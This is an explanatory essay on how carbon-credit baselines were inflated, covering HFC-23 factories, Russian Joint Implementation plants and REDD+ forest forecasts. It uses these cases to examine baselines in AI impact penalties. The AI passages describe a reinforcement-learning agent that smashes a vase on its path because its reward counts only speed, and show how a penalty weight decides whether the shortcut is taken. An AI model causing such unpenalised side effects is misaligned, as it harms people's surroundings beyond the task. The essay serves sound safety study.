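# Manipulated baselines in carbon offsets and what they teach about AI impact measures

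## Baselines in carbon crediting and in AI impact penalties

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is the amount of any greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as one tonne of carbon dioxide. Projects earn credits by avoiding emissions, for example by protecting a forest or burning off the methane from a landfill, or by removing carbon from the air. Companies and governments buy the credits to make up for their own emissions. The number of credits a project earns depends on its baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

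Some AI safety research also uses baselines. Software agents that learn by trial and error pursue whatever their designers reward, and they can cause damage that the designers didn't think to penalize. One proposed safeguard, the impact penalty, reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

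In both fields the baseline describes a world that does not exist, so nobody can measure it. Carbon markets have about twenty years of experience with people whose income depends on how the baseline is estimated. Researchers have studied impact penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, so the carbon record may help show how such a measure behaves when someone gains from distorting it.

### Who sets the baseline and who checks it

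The crediting formula is a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions

The observed figure comes from monitoring, while the baseline comes from the developer, the company or organisation that runs the project and sells the credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025) describes the usual process. The developer picks a methodology, a rulebook that a standard-setting organisation has approved for one type of project, and uses it to work out the baseline. An outside auditor then validates the project's design by checking it against the rules. Once the project is running, the same auditor or another one verifies the monitoring data, and the registry, the organisation that runs the crediting programme, issues the credits.

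Offset Guide's *High quality offsets*, a primer for credit buyers, defines the baseline as what would happen without the expected revenue from credits. This is stricter than defining it as what would happen without the project. For example, a wind farm that pays for itself through electricity sales would be built anyway, so the baseline already includes it and the reduction is zero. A reduction is additional only if it would not have happened without the payment for credits.

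Some baselines are easy to estimate. If a landfill operator captures methane and burns it, the amount burned is a good estimate of the amount that would otherwise have escaped. The baseline for a solar plant is harder to estimate because it depends on which power stations run less when the sun is out. Harder still is the baseline for a forest that somebody might have cleared over the next ten years. The developer must make a forecast baseline, which predicts, before the project period begins, what would happen during it without the project.

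Auditors, like developers, cannot observe what would have happened without the project. They mostly check conformity with specified criteria, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the ICVCM, a body that sets a voluntary quality threshold for the credit market. Buyers often mistake the audit for a judgement on a credit's overall quality. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed a methodology correctly even when the methodology yields a baseline that is far too high.

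In most programmes, the developer selects and pays the auditor. The pool is fairly small, with the ICVCM counting about 80 approved audit bodies across 14 programmes. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast episode *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues that an auditor who rejects a large share of a client's credits is unlikely to get the next contract. The law professor Cary Coglianese adds that the other parties also have reasons to favour generous counts, because developers then have more to sell and buyers want plentiful credits at low prices. Registries gain too. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market, earns fees tied to the number of credits.

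The Offset Guide lists several safeguards that programmes use. Auditors must certify that they have no other conflict of interest, and programmes audit them and limit how often one auditor can verify the same project. Some buyers also pay more for quality when a rating or rule identifies it. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) reports that highly rated forest projects, and credits that international airlines may use, sold at a premium in 2025, when total issuance rose 8%. But buyers still cannot check the baseline for themselves, because it describes what would have happened without the project.

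### What an excess credit does to total emissions

Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without protection. Satellite images show a loss of 600 hectares with the project in place, so the project earns credits for 400. An independent study later finds that the forest would have lost only 700 hectares without the project, so the true saving is 700 − 600 = 100 hectares. The over-crediting ratio is the credited reduction divided by the independently estimated reduction, which here is 400 / 100 = 4.

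Suppose clearing one hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The registry issues 200,000 credits, although the project has kept only 50,000 tonnes out of the air. A power company that had planned to cut its own emissions by 200,000 tonnes buys all the credits and drops the plan. Emissions fall by 50,000 tonnes. If the company had made its cut and not funded the forest project, they would have fallen by 200,000 tonnes, so the purchase leaves 150,000 more tonnes in the atmosphere than the cut would have.

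That result depends on the buyer using the credits in place of cutting its own emissions. A company that would never have made cuts, and buys the credits as a kind of donation, still pays for 50,000 tonnes of real savings. It has overpaid, but emissions are lower than if it had bought nothing. Under a legal cap, credits replace cuts by design, because each credit a company hands over lets it emit a tonne that the cap would otherwise have prohibited.

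A little algebra shows where the excess comes from. Write B for the baseline, K for what would truly have happened and O for what the monitors observed. The project earns B − O. It saved K − O. Subtract the second from the first and O drops out:

excess credits = B − K

If the observed figure is right and the clearing has not moved to a neighboring forest (a problem called leakage), the excess equals the error in the baseline, however well the project performed.

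The project's performance does affect the ratio, (B − O) / (K − O). If the error stays at 300 hectares but the project holds losses to 200 hectares, it earns credits for 800 hectares against a true saving of 500, a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 4 can come from a large forecast error, or from a moderate one combined with a project that achieved very little. If the project achieved nothing, K equals O and the ratio has no finite value, although the number of excess credits is still well defined.

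### How baselines go wrong

In *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, Bushnell (2010) traces two of the market's incentive problems to asymmetric information, because the developer knows more about the project than the regulator does. Economists call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard, terms borrowed from insurance.

In a carbon market, moral hazard means changing one's own behaviour to raise the baseline or the amount credited against it. For example, if a programme sets each forest's baseline at its average annual clearing over the previous five years, a landowner who would normally clear 700 hectares a year can clear 1,000 in each of those years, which raises B to 1,000 while K stays at 700. The extra clearing also releases carbon before any credits are issued. Fixing the baseline does not remove the incentive if credits depend on volume. A factory that earns credits for each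 tonne of waste gas it destroys can still gain by making more of the gas.

Adverse selection occurs when a programme enrols mainly those who would have beaten the baseline without changing anything. For example, a regulator might forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares for each of two forests. Without the programme, the first would lose 700 hectares and the second 1,300, so the forecasts are right on average. The owner of the first forest can enrol, do nothing and collect credits for 300 hectares. The owner of the second would have to save 300 hectares before earning any credits, and may well stay out. If only the first forest joins, the average error among enrolled forests is 300 hectares in the seller's favour.

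The regulator in that example made an honest forecasting error, which is the third way a baseline can be wrong. Crop prices fall, a planned road is never built, or a government changes its land policy, and K ends up at a level nobody predicted. If every landowner had to take part, high and low guesses would tend to cancel out, but voluntary entry prevents this. *Bigger is Better*, a paper by van Benthem and Kerr on avoided deforestation, assumes both that any regulator will make errors in predicting baselines and that participants choose whether to join. Enrolling whole countries instead of single projects does not necessarily solve the problem. Millard-Ball's *Adverse Selection in an Opt-in Emissions Trading Program* examines schemes in which a country earns credits for an entire sector, such as transport, where the regulator still faces large uncertainty about the baseline and entry is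 still optional.

Some forecast errors affect every owner at once. If a recession halves clearing across a region, every owner clears less than forecast, including those with no private knowledge to exploit. In *Adverse selection and emissions offsets*, Bushnell distinguishes the resulting credit sales, which provide information about aggregate emissions, from sales that indicate adverse selection, though the credits look the same in the registry.

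Baselines can also be too low. If the forest in the worked example would really have lost 1,200 hectares, the project saved 600 and earned credits for 400. The other 200 are under-credited, meaning they are real reductions that earn no credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes a hypothetical project that is first over-credited and then under-credited. Its baseline is flat, while the emissions that would have occurred without the project rise each year. The project collects excess credits until 2009, when those emissions reach the baseline, and is under-credited after that. If buyers use all the credits in place of cuts, the project's net effect on emissions is the over-credited total minus the under-credited total. Moral hazard raises the baseline, while adverse selection means that emissions without the project would have been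 lower to begin with. Both increase the over-credited total and reduce the under-credited total.

Regulators sometimes under-credit on purpose to guard against these problems. The UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a draft standard for the United Nations' own credit market, requires a baseline below a conservative estimate of business as usual, meaning emissions without the project. The UN's announcement of an earlier version, published by Scoop as *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, gives 10% below business as usual as an example. In the worked forecast, a 10% cut lowers the baseline from 1,000 hectares to 900. The project then earns credits for 300 hectares against a true saving of 100, so the ratio of credits to true savings falls from 4 to 3. A margin of that size covers a modest error but leaves most of a large one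 in place. Honest developers also lose income on reductions they really made, and some of their projects may no longer be worth starting.

An inflated baseline does not by itself prove that anyone meant to inflate it. The excess B − K is 300 hectares whether a landowner cleared extra forest to raise the average, joined because the forecast was generous, or made the best guess available and was wrong. An investigator needs other evidence to tell these cases apart. Moral hazard should show up as a change in behaviour around the dates or thresholds that matter for crediting, and adverse selection as a difference between owners who joined and similar owners who did not. Even a consistent bias in the developers' favour does not prove intent. On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast, Giles and Coglianese describe laboratory work in which auditors favoured the side they supposedly represented,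 even though the transaction was made up and no money was at stake. The research comes from financial auditing, so applying it to carbon is an inference, but a fair one, because carbon audits leave at least as much to judgement.

### The impact penalty

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its environment at that moment, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent collects a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The "no-op" is the action of doing nothing, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines as having the same effect as switching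 the agent off for that step.

In the standard example, an agent must get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on speed, so the best policy goes straight through the vase. A designer who notices this can add a term for the vase, then one for the lamp, and so on through everything else in the house. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) separates describing the task from describing how the agent should treat everything else. The task is relatively easy to describe because the designer has been thinking about it, but describing the rest means listing everything that should stay as it is, which nobody can finish doing.

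The penalty is a shortcut past the list. People have already arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves, the argument goes, so a big change that the task did not require is more likely to be bad than good. In the general form that Lindner and colleagues give, the agent's reward becomes

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, R(s) is the reward the designer wrote down, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how much deviation matters.

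This formula has the opposite sign from the crediting formula, so a wider gap between baseline and observation earns a developer more but lowers the score of an agent under an impact penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette to explain why irreversible changes should be penalized rather than banned. A ban would stop the agent however much people wanted the omelette, whereas a large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty.

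Such a penalty probably needs some knowledge of human preferences to work. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna presented low impact as a kind of minimal alignment, easier to capture than everything people want, but she thought an impact measure with no human preferences in it would probably not be useful. She cited a puzzle from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The physical change is much the same whether the water is ordinary or special in some way, but people mind the spill only if the water is special.

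Every version of the penalty involves three choices, and the baseline is one of them. Researchers have mainly worked with these:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, given all it has already done.

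In a small simulation, a computer can calculate the second and third baselines exactly by running the same world forward with no-ops. This is not possible outside a simulation, where, as Krakovna pointed out on AXRP, "doing nothing" is poorly defined.

The designer must also choose the deviation measure, d. A simple option is to give the full penalty of 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state, and no penalty otherwise. But breaking one vase then incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states, how much harder each is to reach than it would have been from the baseline. A toy world with two vases, each either whole or broken beyond repair, has four states, which we weight equally. From the baseline, with both vases whole, the agent can reach all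 four. If it breaks one vase, it can still reach two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A related measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with a set of other goals and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each has changed. In its usual form it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

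The remaining choice is the weight, λ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smashing the vase saves one point's worth of time, that the omelette is worth 50 points, and that broken china and broken eggs each count as a deviation of 5. If λ is below 0.2, the penalty for the vase is less than one point, and the agent smashes it. If λ is above 10, the penalty for the eggs exceeds 50 points, and the agent doesn't make the omelette. Any weight between 0.2 and 10 gives the behaviour the designer wanted. This range narrows as the harmless task becomes less valuable or the harmful shortcut becomes more valuable. Once the shortcut is worth more than the task for the same deviation, no single weight can prevent the shortcut and still allow the task.

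## Factories that made more waste gas to earn credits

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant for air conditioners and a raw material for plastics such as non-stick coatings. Factories that make it also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, typically 1.5 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. An operator can reduce the waste by tuning the production process, which also yields a little more refrigerant, or can burn it in an incinerator. Without a rule or a payment, plants usually vent the gas into the air, according to Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*

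The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, paid for the incinerators. It let projects in developing countries sell credits to governments and companies with emissions targets. The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits. By mid-2010 these projects, about twenty in all, had received 52% of all the credits the scheme had ever issued. The 52% figure comes from *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the technical committee that advises the scheme's Executive Board.

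Burning the gas cost very little compared with the price of the credits. *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects*, a 2014 study by the German research institute Öko-Institut, puts the running cost at existing plants below €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008.

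The danger was visible from the start. In a comment on the crediting rules, Öko-Institut (2004) assumed that a kilogram of HCFC-22 cost $1.70 to make and calculated how far credit income would lower that cost in three scenarios. With credits at only $3 each, it fell to $0.67. In the other two scenarios it fell below zero, so a factory could profit even if it gave the refrigerant away.

### Two caps, and what they left open

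The rulebook for these projects was a methodology called AM0001. Its first two versions put no limit on output based on a plant's history. From the third version on, it had two caps:

- A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004.
- The credited waste ratio, which the rulebook calls w, could not exceed 3% or the plant's own lowest annual ratio in those years, whichever was smaller.

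Plants without at least three years of operation in that period could not join, so nobody could build a new factory to collect credits. Leaving aside small corrections, the formula was

credits = 11,700 × the smaller of (HFC-23 destroyed) and (w cap × HCFC-22 output, up to its cap)

The caps stopped a plant from earning more credits by exceeding its past levels of waste gas, but they gave it no reason to go below those levels. Up to the cap, the baseline was however much waste gas the plant made, on the assumption that it would otherwise have vented all of it. An operator who made the process cleaner therefore lowered the baseline and lost credits.

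Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in a year, all within its output cap, with a credited ratio of 3%. If it produces HFC-23 at that ratio, it makes 300 tonnes, burns it and earns 300 × 11,700 = 3,510,000 credits. If it cuts the ratio to 1.1%, it makes 110 tonnes and earns 1,287,000 credits, which is 2,223,000 fewer. At $10 each, those lost credits are worth $22 million a year, more than the $17 million that Öko-Institut estimates it would cost to make the refrigerant. China, where most of the plants were, taxed this income at 65%, but a Chinese operator would still have kept nearly $8 million a year for running the dirtier process.

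If the plant would have run at 1.1% without the scheme, the true saving is 110 tonnes and the over-crediting ratio is 300 / 110, or about 2.7. The incinerator destroys the extra 190 tonnes before they reach the air, but the 2.2 million excess credits cause harm if buyers use them instead of cutting their own emissions.

### What the monitoring reports showed

In 2010, the campaign group CDM Watch, now called Carbon Market Watch, asked the UN to revise the rules. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, drew on 163 monitoring reports and covered all 19 projects registered at the time, 17 of which had already received credits.

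Before crediting began, annual waste ratios for 2000 to 2004 ranged from 1.64% at one plant to 5.44% at another, and at most plants the ratio also varied from year to year. Once credits were available, eleven plants ran steadily at their credited ratio or just above it. Project 449 started below its credited ratio but was above it in every later report. Only three plants moved both above and below their credited ratios.

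Some of this pattern follows from the rule itself. The credited ratio was 3% or the lowest in a plant's recent history, so an operator who changed nothing would normally have been above it. But the rule does not explain why the plants stayed so close to that ratio. A plant running as it always had should have been well above it in some periods. Operators had a financial reason to limit the excess, because HFC-23 uses up raw material that could have become refrigerant. An operator who wanted all the credits at the lowest cost would stay just above the credited ratio.

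Production also rose and fell with the credits available. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the output cap. Project 767, in China, made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it hit the cap, then slowed down or closed, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. Carbon Market Watch also pointed out that the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, even though raw materials became more expensive. The fall would fit an oversupply of HCFC-22 made to earn credits, but prices fall for many reasons and 2008 was an unusual year.

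The strongest evidence came from two plants, project 151 in Mexico and project 1105 in China, that each reached the output cap before the end of a crediting year. For the rest of that year, neither could earn credits from HFC-23, whatever its waste ratio. Both plants' waste ratios were then much lower than when they were earning credits, and well below the ratio at which the scheme credited them. Project 1105 averaged 1.1% over five months from December 2008.

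The factories kept running during a few months when the payment stopped, so their waste ratios from those months show what they did without it. Each plant is compared with itself, with the same equipment and managers, so differences in age or design cannot explain a change in the ratio. A change in the rate of production could have explained it, because the waste ratio depends partly on how hard a plant is running, but the CDM Methodologies Panel found that HCFC-22 output at project 1105 was in its usual range during those months.

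The evidence still covers only two plants and two short periods, and the ratio also varies with the age of the catalyst. The effect at project 1105 was also smaller than in the worked example. The rules capped the plant's credited ratio at its historical low of 1.64%, and 1.64 / 1.1 gives an over-crediting ratio of about 1.5. This plant was already one of the cleanest in the scheme. A plant credited at 3% had more room to inflate its ratio, but there is no uncredited period to show how low that ratio would have gone.

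### The UN panel's reading

The Executive Board asked its Methodologies Panel to investigate. Five days later the World Bank published its own view of the controversy, without disclosing that it had been involved in buying almost 129 million HFC-23 credits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group.

The panel reported in November 2010. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* accepts that the allegations were correct for the plants concerned, but adds that some other plants behaved in the opposite way. The panel did not see it as its job to judge the operators' conduct, and it looked for innocent explanations. A plant that stopped at its cap might have scheduled its annual maintenance for that time of year. The rules also let operators measure the gas concentration several times and choose which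 reading to use, which could make the reported ratios converge even if the process had not changed. Choosing readings this way would not have produced extra gas, but it could still have earned the operators extra credits.

The panel also could not tell whether operators had inflated their output during the years that set the caps. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in 2004, the last of those years. Munnings and colleagues note that the scheme's plans for HFC-23 became public in 2003, early enough for operators to respond, and cite earlier research by Michael Wara that found signs of this. But demand for HCFC-22 was growing fast, which could also explain why output peaked in the last year. The panel rejected the idea that HCFC-22 had become a mere by-product of making HFC-23, because demand for the refrigerant far exceeded the output eligible for credits.

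Even so, it found several ways in which AM0001 could overstate the baseline. It could not rule these out or say which plants they applied to, and it recommended changing the rules. This seems a fair reading of the evidence for the scheme as a whole. It is a weaker objection to the comparison at projects 151 and 1105, because neither maintenance nor growing demand explains why a plant would become cleaner in the months when its credits ran out.

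Schneider (2011) made the same comparison in an academic article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Like the revision request, the article relies on the registered projects' own monitoring data, so it is not an independent test.

### Russian plants after the safeguards went

Russia took part in Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's other crediting scheme, which covered countries with their own emissions targets. For each credit it issued, a country had to cancel one of its emission allowances, which in theory gave its government a reason to refuse bad credits. But Russian industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that Russia had far more allowances than it needed and lost nothing by cancelling some. Countries could also approve projects and issue credits without international oversight,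 and 97% of the scheme's credits were issued that way (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*).

Four Russian plants at two sites earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. The scheme counted each tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Three of the plants at first used the CDM's caps, and the fourth never had any. In June 2011 the projects dropped the caps and backdated the change to the start of 2010.

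In the second quarter of 2011, waste gas at the three plants then began to rise abruptly, reaching levels that none of them had reached before. At the fourth plant, it rose when crediting began. Yeo reports that SF6 waste at one plant reached 16.9% of production, compared with a historical rate of 2%. The increase added 14.9 tonnes of waste and about 356,000 credits for every 100 tonnes of SF6 the plant made. Most of the increase across the four plants came from higher waste ratios rather than higher output, so a boom in demand cannot explain it.

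Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million of the credits issued to the Russian plants for the periods without caps were excess, or 66% to 79% of the total. This implies that the plants received roughly 3 to 5 times as many credits as were justified. CDM plants could inflate their waste gas only up to a ceiling, which prevented over-crediting on the scale seen in Russia.

The auditors did not stop any of this. The original project documents stated that the plants had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the projects began, which would have reduced the credits, and one auditor confirmed this. The revised documents stated that the plants had destroyed none, and another auditor confirmed that. Some monitoring reports recorded more HFC-23 going into the incinerator than the plant had produced.

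The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the findings. But the timing is hard to explain unless the plants were making more waste gas to earn credits, because each plant increased its production just when the extra gas began to earn money, and kept producing more afterward.

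### Did under-crediting make up for it?

The CDM's caps could also cause under-crediting, because a plant earned nothing for gas above them, even gas it would otherwise have released. Munnings and colleagues tried to compare over-crediting with under-crediting at 12 CDM projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013.

The researchers projected each plant's HFC-23 emissions forward from 2002, before operators knew about the scheme, to estimate what would have happened without it. They then compared this estimate with the baseline the CDM had assigned. In the case they considered most realistic, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, but none for 5,941 tonnes that they would have emitted, so the net effect on emissions was almost zero.

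The near-perfect match depends on the growth rate. The central projection has emissions at each plant rising 4.6% a year until 2008 and then staying flat, a path suggested to the researchers by one industry expert. They also tried two others:

| Projection of emissions without the scheme | Over-credited (tonnes of HFC-23) | Under-credited (tonnes of HFC-23) | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
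| Low: plants gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate: modest growth, then flat | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: continued growth, no incinerators | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Neither extreme is very convincing. The low projection assumes that plants would have bought incinerators without being paid, and Munnings and colleagues knew of no plant in a developing country that had. In the high projection, emissions nearly triple between 2002 and 2013. It applies a growth rate for the whole developing world, including factories not yet built, to plants that already existed.

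A bigger problem is that the projections start from 2002 emissions and so build in that year's waste ratio, which averaged 3.2% across the 12 plants. Suppose a plant made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2002 at that ratio, and so 320 tonnes of HFC-23. On the central path this grows by a quarter, to 400 tonnes. If the scheme credits 330 tonnes, the plant is under-credited by 70. But if, without the scheme, output had grown by a quarter and the operator had cut the ratio to 2%, the plant would have made 250 tonnes, so it is over-credited by 80. Evidence from projects 151 and 1105, whose plants are both among the 12, suggests that some operators would have cut the ratio in this way.

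The projections also don't account for sales that a credited plant took from its competitors. In a follow-up to its request, Carbon Market Watch (2010) argued that plants outside the scheme probably had lower waste ratios. If credits helped an old plant undercut a newer one, some of the HFC-23 that the old plant destroyed replaced a smaller amount that the newer plant would have released.

Munnings and colleagues also tested a harsher case, in which projects 767 and 151 would have shut down without credits. With the central growth path, the balance then becomes a net increase of 2,736 tonnes. They say they would need better data to be confident of the result. Their paper establishes that counting only the excess credits exaggerates the harm, since plants destroyed a lot of gas for which they received nothing. Whether this unrewarded destruction really cancelled out the excess credits depends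 on how clean the plants would have become on their own, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

### Why a regulator might pay anyway

Schneider proposed issuing credits for only part of the HFC-23 that plants destroyed. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* (2011), the economist Raphael Calel replied that this would not fix the underlying problem. He argues that a regulator might issue bad credits even if it knew the true baseline, and uses a simple game to show why.

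In the game, a developer first decides whether to start a polluting factory or do something else with the money. If he starts the factory, the Executive Board decides whether to issue credits for cleaning up its emissions. Calel assumes that the factory is worth running only with credits, and that even a cleaned-up factory pollutes more than the alternative. Cleaning up costs less than the damage it prevents, but the developer bears so little of that damage that he won't clean up unless he is paid to.

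Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory emits 100 tonnes, or 10 if it runs an incinerator that costs $5. The alternative business emits nothing and earns $30, while the factory earns $20 before any credits. Credits sell for $1 a tonne, so full credit for the 90 tonnes destroyed is worth $90.

| What happens | Developer earns | Emissions at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the alternative | $30 | 0 tonnes |
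| Factory starts, Board refuses credits | $20 | 100 tonnes |
| Factory starts, Board issues credits | $20 + $90 − $5 = $105 | 10 tonnes |

We can solve this game by starting from the last move. Once the factory is running, the Board faces 100 tonnes of emissions if it refuses to pay and 10 if it pays, so it pays. The developer anticipates this, compares $105 with $30, and starts the factory. The Board would like to deter him by announcing that it will never credit such a project, but he wouldn't believe it, because the Board would be better off breaking its word once the factory was running. The scheme therefore produces 10 tonnes of emissions where there would have been none.

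Calel thinks repeating the game does not help. The Board could refuse a few projects to build a reputation for toughness, but developers do best by always producing, and as long as they do, the Board's best response is always to pay.

The game explains how a regulator could keep paying after the evidence was in, which bad information alone does not explain. But the Board's payoff in the game counts only the factory's emissions, not the buyers'. If buyers use the 90 credits in place of cuts, they emit 90 tonnes more, and the total is 100 tonnes whether the Board pays or refuses. A Board that cared only about total emissions would therefore have no reason to give in. A Board might still give in to keep buyers' costs down, or because it judged itself by how much gas the projects destroyed.

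The Board could also pay something between the full amount and nothing. Suppose it issues only six credits. Once the factory is running, the developer earns 20 + 6 − 5 = $21 if he installs the incinerator and $20 if he doesn't, so he installs it. But before building, he compares $21 from the factory with $30 from the alternative, so he never builds the factory. The Board doesn't have to make a threat it would regret, because a small payment gets the gas destroyed just as well as a large one. It does need to know roughly what destruction costs. It knew this for HFC-23, which makes Schneider's partial crediting look more promising than Calel allowed. Calel's preferred fallback, a fund that pays for the clean-up directly, works on much the same principle.

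### The ratio comes down to 1%

The Board cut the payment four months after Calel's comment appeared. It had put AM0001 on hold in late 2010, and on 25 November 2011 it adopted a revised version, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The revision replaced the old 3% ceiling on the waste ratio with a default of 1%.

That figure is just below the 1.1% that project 1105 reached when it could earn no credits. As long as a plant's rate stays above 1%, its operator earns no extra credits by making more waste per tonne of refrigerant, and can tune the process to make less without losing any. *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel's proposal to the Board, also offered 1.2% to operators who destroyed HFC-23 from production lines outside the scheme, provided that this cut emissions by at least as much as the extra credits represented. The panel saw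 that this could tempt operators to make more waste on those lines to qualify, so it set a minimum size for the lines.

Carbon Market Watch wanted 0.2% because it was concerned about the other cap, on output. Even when a plant earns nothing for extra waste gas, it still earns credits for making more refrigerant, up to that cap. At 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 earned 351 credits, worth $3,510 at $10 each, or about twice what the refrigerant cost to make. At 1%, it earns 117 credits, worth $1,170, which still covers more than two thirds of the cost. At 0.2%, the credits are worth $234. CDM Watch (2011) argued that anything higher would keep old plants running while countries were trying to phase out HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, under an international agreement. To address this, an earlier draft of the revision based the output cap on a plant's average past output instead of its maximum.

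The change was also slow to take effect. CDM Watch's *The Latest on HFC-23* pointed out that the new rules would apply to a project only when it renewed its crediting period, which lasted seven or ten years. By then the main buyers were leaving. The European Union stopped its companies from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and the general price of CDM credits fell to well below €1.

The stricter ratio left a large margin for error. Öko-Institut projected that in 2020 the existing CDM plants could destroy HFC-23 equivalent to 101 million tonnes of carbon dioxide but earn at most 27 million credits, partly because of the new rules and partly because some crediting periods would have ended. In 2014 there was concern that operators earning so little from credits would switch off their incinerators and vent the gas again. Öko-Institut did not know whether any had.

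## Forest projects that forecast too much deforestation

Unlike the HFC-23 plant operators, who earned credits for destroying gas they made themselves, a forest developer earns credits for preventing clearing that it expects other people to do. It has to forecast that clearing years before anyone can check the forecast. These projects are usually called REDD+, short for Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation. *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West et al., 2025) reports that their credits make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market.

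### How a developer built the forecast

Most of the early projects used one of four methodologies that Verra had approved, known by the codes VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, worked through the rules of all four. Building a baseline took roughly five steps, and the developer had a choice at each one:

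1. Choose a methodology. Each has its own conditions, but some forests could qualify under more than one.
2. Choose a reference area. A forest worth protecting has usually lost few trees, so its own history gives a developer little to extrapolate from. The developer instead measures clearing on other land with similar terrain, roads, farmers and laws. VM0006 and VM0015 generally required such features to fall within 10% of the project's values and VM0007 within 20%, while VM0009 set no range.
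3. Measure past clearing in the reference area, typically over ten years. Developers did this from satellite images, using their own locally trained classification of what counts as forest.
4. Fit a model to that history and run it forward. Depending on the methodology, the model could be an average, a straight line, a curve or a computer simulation.
5. Apply the forecast to the project. VM0006 and VM0009 applied the reference area's rate of loss to the project. VM0007 and VM0015 forecast a total for a wider region and used a risk map to decide where the clearing would happen. Only clearing that the map placed inside the project counted.

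A project's reference area could be far from the forest it was protecting. Project 934, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, used one about 650 kilometres away. West and colleagues note that this land was apparently more heavily populated, closer to big markets and under different policies.

The choice of model matters most when the forecast runs for decades. VM0009 used a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S: clearing starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the forest runs out. In its simplest form, the share of forest lost by year t is

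1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where a and b are numbers that the developer fits to past clearing. Suppose that a reference area had lost 1% of its forest ten years before the project began and 3% by the start date. A straight line through those two points reaches 5% after ten years of the project and 9% after thirty. The logistic curve through the same points (a = −3.48, b = 0.112) reaches nearly 9% after ten years and 47% after thirty. Over its lifetime, the project could earn credits for 44% of the forest with the curve and 6% with the line, although both models fit the past equally well.

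VM0009 allowed developers to add other variables, such as population density, but gave little guidance on how. By March 2022 only two projects had added one. In the rest, the forecast of clearing depended only on time, so a new law or a fall in crop prices could not change it.

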